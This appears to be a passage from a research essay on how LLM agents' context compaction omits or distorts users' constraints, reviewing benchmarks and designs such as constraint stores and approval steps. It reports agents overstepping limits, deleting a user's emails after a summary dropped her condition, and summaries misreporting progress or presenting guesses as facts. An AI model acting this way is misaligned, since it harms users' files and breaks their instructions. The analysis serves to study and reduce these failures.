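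OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, and it tells the model to write "(none)" there if the user mentioned none. If the model overlooks a constraint and writes "(none)", it turns an omission into a distortion, because the next summarizer or the agent itself would read that the user had set no limits.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found that compactors kept 17% of side constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found that real sessions kept 81% of constraints. The figures differ mainly because the two studies measured different things.

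| | Wang and colleagues, main tests | Salle and colleagues, real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 15 that the researchers wrote and inserted | 269 that users gave while coding |
| Histories | Chats, tool use and web research, often joined from several sources | 44 coding sessions |
| Compactors | Mostly small open models, plus GPT-5.4-mini and two methods that don't use a language model to summarize | Claude Code with the models its users had chosen |
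| Constraints kept | 17% | 81% |

The 17% is an average over very different compactors. One keeps the last five turns, and another deletes individual words. Both kept almost none of the constraints, and without them the average rises to about 23%. The best result, 98%, came from GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt on histories of web research. The same model and prompt kept 6.7% of the constraints on histories of ordinary chat.

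Those chat histories were particularly difficult. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, with the constraint at the beginning, so an instruction to use metric units might come before a hundred thousand tokens about other things. Most compactors kept a constraint more often when it came later in the history. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in the tool-use scenario. The summaries were also short, usually between 350 and 860 tokens, or about 182 times shorter than the originals. That leaves little room for detail, but a constraint takes only a sentence, so length alone doesn't explain why it was dropped.

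The studies also differed in which instructions they counted as constraints. More than a third of the constraints from the real sessions were requirements for what to build, which summaries rarely lost. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as something other than the task's main goal, so the fairer comparison is with instructions about how to work and what not to touch. Summaries in the real sessions kept about 64% of these instructions.

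The remaining gap could come from the artificial histories or from the weaker models. Wang and colleagues tested the first possibility by taking 126 constraints from real reports of software problems and the records of agents that had worked on those problems. No compactor kept more than 28.6%, so inserting artificial constraints can't explain the whole gap. The choice of model probably matters a great deal. In ProgramBench, where every model had the same rules and prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries kept 9% of the rules and Claude Opus 4.6's kept 83%, a wider difference than the gap between the two studies.

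Therefore, neither 17% nor 81% is a general rate for AI agents. A developer who wants to know how often her agent loses constraints has to test it with its own model, prompt and users.

### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's default prompt with an explicit instruction to preserve constraints. On the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, another open model. The summaries still lost most of the constraints.

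They got much better results by keeping the user's lasting instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for an instruction that should continue to apply. If it finds one, it writes the instruction as one sentence and adds it to the list, with a short quotation from the user as evidence. After each compaction, the program attaches the list to the new summary. The summarizer never rewrites the list, so repeated compactions can't degrade it.

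The list kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of constraints, depending on the scenario. To see whether agents would follow the constraints, the researchers asked a model to choose between two responses, only one of which obeyed. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and between 93.4% and 96.3% of the time with the list attached.

The list even did better than the full history. With the full history, which included the constraint, the model obeyed only 59% to 71% of the time. The constraint was more effective near the end of a short context than at the start of a very long one. An agent given its old transcript may therefore still fail to act on the line that matters, which is another reason the transcript may not help.

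Like human memory as Mahr and Csibra describe it, the list records where information came from. It shows that an instruction came from the user and quotes her words, so the agent has some basis for relying on it. An ordinary summary can state a user's order, a test result and a guess with the same confidence.

However, these results come from favourable conditions. The inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognize. The small model is instructed to record something only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and to leave out uncertain cases. Ruth's "delete nothing until I confirm" might fail this test, because it sounds like part of one cleaning job. The list did worst on constraints about what the agent may do, keeping 88.2% on average, and these are the most likely to protect someone's files.

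A list that only grows can also become wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how the small model adds constraints but not how it removes them. If Ruth confirms the deletion, the instruction to wait might stay on the list. Waiting unnecessarily is safer than deleting too soon, but after a few such errors Ruth may start approving everything without reading it.

### Who pays for the error?

If John wrongly remembers turning off the oven, his own kitchen may burn. Memory errors can also harm other people. A witness who wrongly remembers a green car may send someone else to prison. But in daily life, a person who misremembers an appointment usually misses it, and then has a reason to start writing appointments down.

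An agent's position is closer to the witness's. The agent lost nothing when it deleted Yue's emails. It apologized, promised not to do it again, and wrote her rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that this file's contents survive compaction, so the rule may well help in future. But Yue had to notice the deletions, stop them and explain what was wrong before the agent recorded the rule.

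The agent couldn't easily notice the omission itself. A person who has forgotten an instruction may still vaguely remember that there was one, and can ask, but a well-written summary shows no sign that a sentence is missing. Users can't easily notice either. Half of the constraints that summaries dropped in the real coding sessions never came up again, so nothing alerted anyone to the loss. When compaction returns an encrypted item, the user can't read the summary to check for omissions.

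Developers do bear some of the harm, because customers who lose files may leave or complain. But this depends on somebody tracing the damage to a summary. Ruth may instead blame the agent's judgment or wonder whether her instruction was clear enough, and the developer's benchmark scores may still look fine.

The most dependable check on a dangerous action doesn't rely on the summary. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool worked whenever the agent called it. If the program had required the user's approval for each deletion, the agent could have lost the constraint in all 20 summaries without deleting a single email. A developer can build this protection for deleting files, sending messages or spending money because she knows in advance that these actions can do harm, but she can't build it for every instruction a user might give, such as to leave the third chapter alone because a colleague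 is still working on it.

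## Does an agent gain anything from losing detail, and must it pay in errors?

An approval step can stop an agent from deleting files after its summary has dropped the user's condition, but that leaves open whether the summary had to drop the condition. The argument about human memory is that we couldn't have certain benefits without some errors. It applies to an agent's summaries only if the agent gains something from losing detail and couldn't get that gain without the errors.

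An agent could gain from losing detail in three ways. Compaction lets it keep working once its history no longer fits in the context window. The model might also use a shorter context better. And a summary might preserve the gist, which could help the agent generalize, as Schacter and colleagues argue it helps people.

### Room to continue

An agent that fills its window has to stop or give something up, so room to continue is a real benefit. Some omission is also unavoidable, as Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, show with a short argument. Write C(H) for the summary of a history H. Because a summary discards information, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

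C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If a later question depends on how the two histories differ, the agent can't answer it from the summary.

Suppose that in H₁ the agent finished comparing old-backup with the cloud and every file matched, while in H₂, as in Ruth's case, the connection dropped after 40% of the files. The summary "Compared old-backup with the cloud and found no mismatches" is true in both histories, but it omits whether the comparison finished, so the agent can't tell whether the copy is complete. Ruth's summarizer wrote "is a complete copy", which only H₁ supports. The argument therefore shows that a compactor must omit things, but not that it must distort them, since it can always write something vaguer or leave the subject out.

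Some methods free space in the context without rewriting anything. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears tool results, oldest first, once the context passes a threshold. Anthropic suggests it for large results that the agent can fetch again, such as file contents.

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) go further in *Beyond Compaction*, with an agent that labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When the context exceeds a limit, a fixed rule removes old actions first, because their effects are already in the files, and it never removes the user's messages. An agent using this method worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session, with a limit of 80,000 tokens, and completed 68.25% of them. Agents that started every task afresh completed 68.40%. These tasks don't depend on one another, so forgetting earlier ones should do little harm. The method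 also still uses some summaries, since the agent writes a short description of what each exploration found.

Omissions can be reduced too. Chai and colleagues' system takes the internal state that a model computed when it first read the old text, stores it outside the graphics processor's memory, and brings back the blocks that seem relevant at each step. Qwen3.8-27B completed 48.4% of a set of long coding tasks with this system and 43.8% with compaction alone. Saving the history to disk didn't help in Salle and colleagues' experiments, but there the agent had to decide to look at it.

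### Does a shorter context work better?

If models use long contexts badly, losing detail could help an agent even when it has room to keep that detail. The best-known evidence that they do is the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models often miss information in the middle of a long text that they would find near the beginning or end.

How much a longer context reduces accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave models lists of measurements of how strongly various drugs act on their targets, many of them easy to confuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts, which took up 97.5% of its context window, although Zahn and Chana had expected accuracy to fall as the list grew. The older GPT-4o answered none correctly with 3,000. Zahn and Chana acknowledge that looking up a fact with one correct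 answer is probably easier than finding a relevant passage in a story.

Following an old instruction may be even harder. Wang and colleagues' model followed the user's constraint more often when given a short summary and a separate list of constraints than when given the full history, but only because the list kept the line stating that constraint.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of handling a coding agent's history over whole tasks. The first kept everything. The second, *observation masking*, replaced tool outputs more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The third summarized older turns and kept the most recent ones in full. The table shows the share of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that each agent solved and the average cost per task. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned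 at length before acting.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

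Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain point, more context hurts an agent's performance. Their evidence is weak. Three of the five agents did better with a shortened history, but none of those gains was statistically significant. The only significant changes in success were the two decreases in the last row.

The evidence is much better that shortening the history saves money and that summaries add little. Masking, which deletes old tool outputs, was the cheapest method in four of the five cases. Where summarizing solved more tasks than masking, the difference was at most one percentage point. Tool outputs made up about 84% of the text in an average turn, so deleting the old ones achieved most of what a summary could, without adding new text that might contain false claims. But masking only slows the growth of the history, so a long enough task will still need another method.

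Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports a larger gain from clearing old tool results, which improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks, and by 39% when the model could also save notes to files. These are relative improvements without the underlying scores, so 29% could mean a rise from 50 to 64.5 or from 10 to 12.9. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better use of a shorter context, because clearing may have kept agents from running out of room before they finished, as it did in a separate 100-turn test. Either way, the method deletes text without rewriting it, so the gain doesn't depend on distortion.

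Semenov and Dorofeev's results suggest that a shorter context often does no harm, but not that it helps. Raising the context limit above 120,000 tokens didn't improve accuracy. Lowering it to about 50,000 didn't reduce accuracy, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent re-examined parts of the code.

### How much does compaction cost?

*CompAct-Bench* offers the most detailed account of what agents lose. Its researchers proceeded as follows:

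1. They ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept 200 tasks that it solved every time. These were 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office-style tasks from an internal collection.
2. They took one successful run of each task and cut it off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
3. Twelve models each compacted the history before the cut to about 10% of its length. The original task instruction stayed in place word for word.
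4. An agent continued three times from each compacted history, with the files as they had been at the cut. The agent was the same for every compactor, and it could take no more actions than the original run had taken after that point.

The agents completed 56.7% of tasks on average. Claude Opus 5 was the best compactor, at 68.5%, and the worst reached 46.0%. The averages were 74% for software repairs, 43% for web searches and 32% for office tasks.

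We can't attribute the whole fall from 100% to compaction, because the researchers didn't let any agent continue with its full history under the same limit on actions. A task that an agent solves nine times in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three screening runs, and the agent will still fail it one time in ten afterwards. The limit may also cause failures, because an agent with its full history might need a few more actions than one particular successful run did. Over 91% of the failures in each kind of task came from running out of actions. Even successful agents typically used 86% of their allowance on software repairs and 93% on office tasks.

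The comparison between compactors doesn't have this problem, since they all faced the same tasks and limits. They also saved nearly the same amount of space, so the worst compactor's extra failures didn't free up extra room, and an agent could have avoided many of them by using a better compactor. The four strongest compactors all failed on the same 14% of tasks, or about 27. On each of the other tasks, at least one of the four wrote a good enough summary, though this is partly luck, because four compactors get more chances than one.

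### When the files remember

An omission does less harm if the agent can recover the information elsewhere. To measure this, *CompAct-Bench* also ran agents with the task instruction but no history or summary. The table shows their success rates alongside the average success rate with a summary.

| Point of the cut | Coding, original files only | Coding, edited files only | Coding, edited files and summary | Search, no summary | Search, summary |
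|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 26.9% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% | 15.4% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% | 7.4% | 34.6% |

When the cut came a quarter of the way through a coding task, agents did about as well with only the edited files as with a summary. When it came later, the summary added about 14 points, presumably because it recorded things the code doesn't show, such as why the agent had rejected another repair. Agents that had edited a file before the cut succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that hadn't.

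A web search leaves no such trace. Everything the agent has learned is in its history, so the summary added 26 to 27 points at every stage. Even so, success fell as the search went on and the summary had to hold more information.

### What omissions and distortions do

To find out what went wrong, the *CompAct-Bench* researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol list the information each agent needed to continue, about 28 items per task, and compare these lists with the summaries. The researchers checked a sample of its judgments. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Omissions were about 4.5 times as common as distortions, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that omissions caused most failures.

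GPT-5.6-Sol also labelled six types of error in the summaries, and a summary could contain several. The table shows how often each type occurred when an agent failed, either by stopping early (usually with a wrong answer) or by running out of actions.

| Error | What is wrong with the summary | Stopped early | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | It lacks an important fact | 47.8% | 48.8% |
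| Factual distortion | It contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | It turns an open guess into a conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | It drops or reopens a settled question | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Progress or state loss | It misstates what is done or still to do | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | It changes or loses a requirement | 25.4% | 24.3% |

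The claim that Ruth's old-backup "is a complete copy" would count as premature commitment, since the agent had only guessed it.

Omissions and distortions tend to hurt agents differently. Among the failed runs, agents whose summaries had a critical omission were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Agents were 10.5 points more likely to act on an unconfirmed guess if their summaries distorted a constraint or goal, and 7.3 points more likely if they distorted a fact. An agent that lacks a fact often wastes time looking for it, while one that has a false fact sees no reason to look. These figures cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents succeed despite the same errors.

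### Is the length of a summary tuned?

A well-adjusted compactor should keep more when there is more worth keeping. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, tested whether four open models do this. When the history grew from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015, falling from 48% of the history's length to 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made almost no difference. The models did respond somewhat with a history of 4,000 tokens, where asking for three paragraphs instead of one sentence raised the length from roughly 400 tokens to 600.

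Cim and colleagues suggest that the models learned how long a summary should be from training examples, many of which run to half a page or a page. If they are right, agents write short summaries because summaries of ordinary documents are short, not because short summaries help agents.

Newer models show a similar tendency. In *CompAct-Bench*, three of them tried to compact office-task histories of about 272,000 characters to various lengths. Whether the target was 20% or 80% of the original length, the summaries were typically 12% to 14%. The researchers got summaries close to 10% only by measuring each attempt and asking the model to revise it, which took about five to twelve calls on average, depending on the model.

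Summaries can be well tuned even if their length barely changes as the history grows. An agent that has read fifty files may need to remember only which one contains the fault. The variation between summaries of the same history is harder to explain. Cim and colleagues had each model summarize identical histories ten times. For gpt-oss-120B, the standard deviation of the length rose from 20% of the average at 4,000 tokens to 69% at 96,000. The summaries' similarity in meaning fell from 0.83 to 0.62, where 1 means identical. If the model reliably kept what the agent needs, its summaries shouldn't vary so much.

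This counts against the idea that an ordinary prompted summarizer discards the right amount of detail. It is weaker evidence about trained summarizers, since Li and colleagues found that rewarding task success made summaries longer and more detailed.

### Does the gist help an agent generalize?

An agent might benefit from keeping the gist if its summary replaced many particular results with a general lesson it could apply to a new problem. But an agent can also generalize badly and get the errors without the benefit. The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, for example, added spurious rules to their stored lessons.

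Zahn and Chana allow that compression may be adequate when an agent needs only the gist. Their test shows that heavy compression needn't produce false memories. They had Claude reduce 2,000 drug facts to a summary about 37 times shorter, then asked it about the original facts. It answered 40% of the questions correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%. Unlike the models in the word-list studies, Claude had only the summary. But a model is unlikely to guess at precise measurements. It might make more errors with a list of sleep-related words compacted to "words about sleep".

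Gu and colleagues make the best case for human-like forgetting in agents, since removing old preferences and dangerous content can make an agent's memory more useful. One *CompAct-Bench* search gives this some support. The agent had spent 145 rounds considering about fifty literary critics and collected 700,000 characters of text, mostly search results. After compaction, agents working from eleven of the twelve summaries generally found the answer, typically within 14 actions, while the original run had needed another 49. A fresh attempt with the full history might also have been quicker, but removing so many dead ends plausibly helped.

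Like *Forgetting as a Feature*, Gu and colleagues defend only omission. Semenov and Dorofeev list invented content among the faults of compaction.

### Does a summarizer have a second job?

In Schacter's account, people distort the past because memory also supplies pieces for imagining the future. A summarizer has to look ahead too, since it must guess what the agent will need and often proposes the next steps. If looking ahead required mixing guesses with facts, some distortion might be hard to avoid.

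The search for the critic shows how this could happen. The agent had to find out who had published an article about a critic whom an academic had called a gift to the world. Early in the search, it came across an obituary that used those words about the novelist Chinua Achebe, and later an article about the women in his books, but it opened neither. GPT-5.6-Sol connected the two in its summary and proposed the right publisher. It also guessed the article's volume, year and page numbers, and got them wrong.

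In this case, going beyond the record produced both a useful idea and several errors, as constructive memory is supposed to do. But in its summary the agent called the solution probable and noted that it still needed confirmation. The agent then checked it, corrected the details and answered after three actions. Looking ahead made wrong guesses likely, but the agent didn't have to record them as facts.

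People can't always tell what they remember from what they imagine, because the two may feel alike. A summarizer has the history in its context while it writes, so it can copy what the history contains and label anything it adds. It may overlook something in a very long history, but that is a reading error, and no benefit depends on it.

Labelling a guess might take up space, which compaction is meant to save, but another *CompAct-Bench* search suggests that the extra length can be negligible. The agent was looking for an article with seven authors, found a promising one with eight, and moved on. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors, and all were about the same length. Three treated the article as ruled out and one merely noted the mismatch. The agents working from these four all succeeded, two of them within six actions. The other eight summaries left open the possibility that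 the article was the right one. Of the agents working from those, three succeeded after 22 to 36 actions and five ran out of actions.

The mistake here was too much doubt, so adding "probably" to every sentence wouldn't have helped. A good summary has to be exactly as certain as the history was. Even that may not be enough. In a search for a school with a Latin name, two summaries gave Emmanuel College as the answer, and their agents answered wrongly after two actions. Several other summaries included the fact that "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, but most of their agents eventually settled on a different wrong school. The researchers chose these cases as clear illustrations, so they don't show how often certainty decides the outcome.

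Accuracy may still require more time and money. In one of Cim and colleagues' tests, a small model that compacted its history every 16,000 tokens already spent 62% of its running time on compaction, and checking each sentence of the summary against the history would add to that. A developer might reasonably accept a few distortions in exchange for a faster, cheaper summarizer, though Ruth might prefer to wait another minute for a more accurate summary.

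## What would have to be true for a summarizer's losses to count as functional?

A summarizer can be fast, cheap to run and useful even though some of its losses help nobody, so each loss has to be judged individually. A loss is functional if it meets six conditions. Omissions and distortions have to meet them separately, because a good reason to leave something out doesn't justify writing something false.

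1. *Benefit:* someone gains something that we can name and measure. This fails if the gain doesn't appear, or if it goes to someone else, as when a shorter summary saves the developer money but does nothing for Ruth.
2. *Cause:* the loss itself produces the benefit. This fails for an omission if agents do at least as well when someone restores the missing detail, and for a distortion if they do at least as well when someone corrects the false sentence.
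3. *Selectivity:* the summarizer loses what matters least. This fails if important details go missing as often as trivial ones, or if false sentences are as common about dangerous matters, such as whether a backup is complete, as about harmless ones.
4. *History:* the omission or distortion persists because of the benefit. This fails if it was just as common before anyone tested or trained the summarizer, or if it stays just as common after training in which it brings no benefit.
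5. *Feedback:* the harm from bad omissions and distortions reaches whatever shapes the compactor, such as the engineer who writes the prompt or the reward used in training. This fails if Ruth can lose her files and the next version is no different.
6. *Setting:* the checks that caught errors while developers were shaping the compactor also exist where people use it. This fails for omissions if the agent could reread everything it needed during testing but can't do so in use. It fails for distortions if tests used to expose false claims and no longer do.

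### Which conditions does each claim need?

Different theories of function require different conditions, so a reader who rejects one theory can ignore its row in this table and use the rest.

| Claim about an omission or distortion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| It benefits someone now | Benefit and cause |
| It plays a causal role | Cause, with some ability of the agent in place of a person's benefit |
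| Its designer intended it | Only the intention |
| It is part of a use plan | Good reason to expect benefit and cause |
| It has a selected-effects function | History, which includes cause in earlier versions |
| It is an unavoidable by-product | Benefit, and no way to keep the benefit without the loss |
| It is an acceptable price | Benefit, selectivity, feedback and setting, and either cause or unavoidability |

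Schacter claims that human memory errors are by-products, so his claim can be true even if the errors themselves help no one. No theory of function requires the conditions on feedback and setting, but both are reasons to expect that losses that did little harm in testing will do little harm in use.

Under the row about intention, a summarizer's loss can count as a malfunction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's prompt, which lists "constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include. If a summarizer following this prompt drops Ruth's condition, it has malfunctioned by its designers' standard, no matter how much space it saved.

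### Does the agent gain from the loss?

Some agents do better with less of their history. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that itemized expense reports. It completed 71.0% of them with its full history, 79.0% when the program kept only the last five tool calls, and 91.6% when the program also added a short summary of earlier progress. Removing older tool calls helped because old snapshots of the forms had been misleading the agent. Adding the summary helped because the agent tended to stop too soon without a record of its earlier work.

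In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026), a model directing robots had a rescue success of 98.1% when given a summary of the current state and 83.1% when given the full history. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning raised its average score on 80 tasks from 0.63 to 0.72. Two controls based on random selection also beat the original agent, both averaging 0.68, so careful selection can't explain the whole gain. On coding tasks, however, the random controls lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.60 and 0.55.

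These comparisons can't show whether an agent gained from losing the detail or only from not having it in view, because none of them let the agent look up what it had lost. Salle and colleagues did give agents a saved history to search, but they didn't compare them with agents that had the full history in context. An experiment with three arms could separate the possibilities:

1. Researchers collect 400 unfinished tasks whose histories still fit in the context window. A summarizer writes one summary of each history.
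2. An agent continues each task three times from the same state of the files. It receives the summary alone, the full history followed by the same summary, or the summary and a tool for searching the history.
3. Each agent has the same budget of 50,000 further tokens, covering everything it writes and everything new it reads, including search results. The material it starts with doesn't count.
4. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task and breaks none of the user's conditions.

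Every history still fits in the context window, so no arm gains an advantage from having room to continue. Any short summary would provide that advantage, whatever it left out. The full-history arm also includes the summary, because a summary might help just by drawing attention to the main points. The three arms therefore differ only in how much of the omitted detail the agent can access.

The success rates below are invented. With 400 tasks, a gap of less than about seven percentage points could be due to chance.

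| Invented result | Summary alone | Full history and summary | Summary and search | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 58% | 59% | Losing the detail helps |
| B | 70% | 58% | 71% | Keeping the detail out of view helps, but losing it doesn't |
| C | 58% | 70% | 69% | The loss does harm, and searching repairs it |
| D | 58% | 70% | 59% | The loss does harm, and searching doesn't repair it |
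| E | 65% | 64% | 65% | The loss neither helps nor harms |

Only result A would fully support the claim that the omissions are functional. Result B would justify taking old text out of the context, but not preventing the agent from retrieving it. Results C and D would refute the claim. Result E would show that the omissions were harmless, but not that they had a function.

Even with result A, a summary could help the agent by dropping old test output but hurt it by dropping a condition the user set. The researchers should therefore restore one kind of detail at a time, cutting the same number of tokens elsewhere. If restoring users' conditions raised success from 70% to 79%, omitting them would not be functional, even though the summary's omissions would still help overall.

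Testing distortions requires another comparison, because the three arms vary only what is missing. Someone would correct every false sentence while keeping the summary the same length, and the agent would retry the task with only the corrected summary. A drop in success from 70% to 60% would mean the false sentences had been helping, while a rise to 80% would mean they had been doing harm.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* comes close to this test. Its method deletes any summary entry that has no source in the environment's output or the previous summary. On AppWorld, the share of tasks that a GPT-5.6 Luna agent completed in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, and this share also rose in the other three settings. The researchers also traced 35 failed runs that used the original summaries. In 29 of them, the agent failed by acting on a particular entry, and 25 of those entries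 had no support or contradicted the record. One user had asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

These results make it unlikely that unsupported entries help agents overall, but the researchers found that 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones. Deleting entries also made the summaries shorter, which may account for some of the gain.

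### Which losses does the limit on length force?

A loss that brings no benefit may still be excusable if no summary of the same length could have avoided it. Tirmazi and colleagues provide a way to prove this for some losses. They treat compaction as a game in which a compactor must reduce a set of items to a limited number of bits. It can only choose which items to keep in the *Context Selection Game*, but can write anything that fits in the *Context Generation Game*. After compaction, a question is given that must be answered from the compacted text alone.

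They prove that the generation game is equivalent to a known mathematical problem in which Alice, who knows the history, sends Bob a single message without knowing what question he will face. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as Alice's shortest message, so existing results about such messages also apply to summaries.

One of those results concerns whether an item was on a list of N items. Suppose the compacted text must never lead to a "no" for an item that was on the list, and may lead to a wrong "yes" for at most a fraction ε of other items. For an arbitrary list, it needs at least

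N × log₂(1/ε) bits

For 15,000 web addresses and a 1% rate of wrong "yes" answers, the minimum is 15,000 × 6.64, or about 100,000 bits. A shorter text cannot be that accurate.

Tirmazi and colleagues then tested Anthropic's compaction with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the model 15,000 web addresses and told it that it would later be asked only whether given addresses were on the list. In three runs it wrote summaries of about 14,000 bits, and the answers based on them were wrong 50.5% to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the whole list in context, the model was wrong 2% of the time, so compaction caused nearly all the errors.

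The length of the summaries explains only some of the errors. In the same space, a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would be wrong about a third of the time. But a language model may be unable to read one, and the theory covers only how much information fits, not whether a model can use it.

The errors in the summaries were mostly omissions. The model described the kinds of address on the list and acknowledged that its summary couldn't identify individual ones. The false answers came afterwards, because the test accepted only "yes" or "no". In one run the model answered "no" for 97% of the addresses that had been on the list, and in another it answered "yes" for 48% of those that hadn't. Allowing "I don't know" would have let the model avoid these errors even with the same summary.

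The theory also shows that rewriting can save space without introducing errors. Suppose a history mentions some of 1,024 possible items, each of which takes 10 bits to name, and the compacted text must identify exactly which ones the history mentions. A method that can only keep or drop items may need 10,240 bits, while a method that can write anything needs only 1,024, one "yes" or "no" for each possible item.

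None of this justifies dropping Ruth's condition, since one sentence fits easily into a summary of several thousand tokens. Choosing which sentences to keep is harder, and depends on which errors count. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish a low average error over the questions likely to arise from a low error in every case. A summarizer can achieve the first and still fail on a rare question, such as whether the agent may delete anything yet.

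### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Developers can partly measure selectivity by seeing what an agent goes on to use. An agent that is already working from a summary is no help, because it will act consistently with the summary's mistakes. Slipstream, the system built by Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem as follows:

1. When the history reaches the threshold, the agent keeps working from it while a compactor writes a summary in parallel. The agent takes about two more steps on web searches and four on coding tasks before the summary is ready.
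2. A model acting as judge checks whether the summary contains the facts that those steps relied on, and whether it would lead the agent to pursue the same plan.
3. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, it replaces the old history, and the agent continues from it together with the new steps. Otherwise the program first uses the judge's diagnosis to repair it.

In one example, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified one of them, Tom. Its summary left out Tom, who was the right answer, and listed only the other two. An agent with the full history would have kept checking Tom, so comparing the two agents would have exposed the omission. The same comparison can expose a distortion, as in another example where a summary replaced the name of a performer, Tom Thumb, with someone else's and the agent searched for the wrong person.

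Slipstream improved success in all 12 configurations that Chen and colleagues tested, by between 1.3 and 8.8 percentage points. In a further test on coding tasks, writing the summary in parallel without judging it brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the judging. The judge rejected at most 8.5% of summaries, which suggests that repairing a small share of them can help noticeably.

The check covers only what comes up soon. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the errors that visibly changed an agent's course on coding tasks did so within three steps. But Ruth's agent might spend its next three steps comparing old-backup with the cloud. A summary that left out her condition would then pass the check, and the agent might try to delete the folder ten steps later. The false claim that the copy is complete would be easier to catch, because the agent would still be checking the copy.

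Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, build a similar comparison into training. For each token that the agent writes after a compaction, they compare the model's probabilities given the summary with its probabilities given the full history. In simplified form, the penalty on the summary is

D = Σ KL( π(token | summary) ‖ π(token | full history) )

Here π stands for the model's probabilities, and the sum covers the agent's tokens up to the next compaction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. Each summary therefore gets its own score, which the task reward alone can't provide.

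A small model trained on the task reward plus this penalty scored 4.6 percentage points higher on web research and 4.3 higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on the task reward alone. The penalty applies to every change in behaviour, so it would discourage even helpful omissions and distortions. The improvement therefore suggests that most losses that changed the agent's behaviour weren't helping. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the method also trains the agent to act after compaction as it would have with the full history.

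### Four designs

The table applies the conditions to four designs. *Truncation* keeps the most recent text and deletes the rest. The *constraint store* is a separate list of the user's lasting instructions, like the one Wang and colleagues attached to each summary. Many entries are judgements based on indirect evidence.

| Design and loss | Benefit | Cause | Selectivity | History | Feedback | Setting |
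|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, omissions | Room | Yes | No, age decides | Possible | Through complaints | Depends on use |
| Truncation, distortions | None written | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prompted summary, omissions | Room | For some details | Partial | Unproven | Through complaints | Often fails |
| Prompted summary, distortions | None shown | Evidence against | Not shown | Unproven | Through complaints | Often fails |
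| Reward-trained summary, omissions | Room | For some details | For what the reward covers | Possible | For what the reward covers | Often fails |
| Reward-trained summary, distortions | None shown | Untested | Untested | Possible | For what the reward covers | Often fails |
| Summary with constraint store, omissions | Room | For some details | Better for users' conditions | Unproven | Through complaints | Better for users' conditions |
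| Summary with constraint store, distortions | None shown | Evidence against | Not shown | Unproven | Through complaints | Better for users' conditions |

A benefit from an omission is weak evidence that the omission is functional. Truncation makes room by deleting old text, but when Min and colleagues tried it on AppWorld, the agent completed 53.2% of tasks, compared with 78.6% using a prompted summary and 84.1% using the full history. On the hardest tasks, truncation reduced the success rate to 18.5%. Truncation writes no false sentences, but the text it leaves can still mislead. If it keeps "delete the folder" and drops an earlier "only after I confirm", the agent could take the instruction as unconditional.

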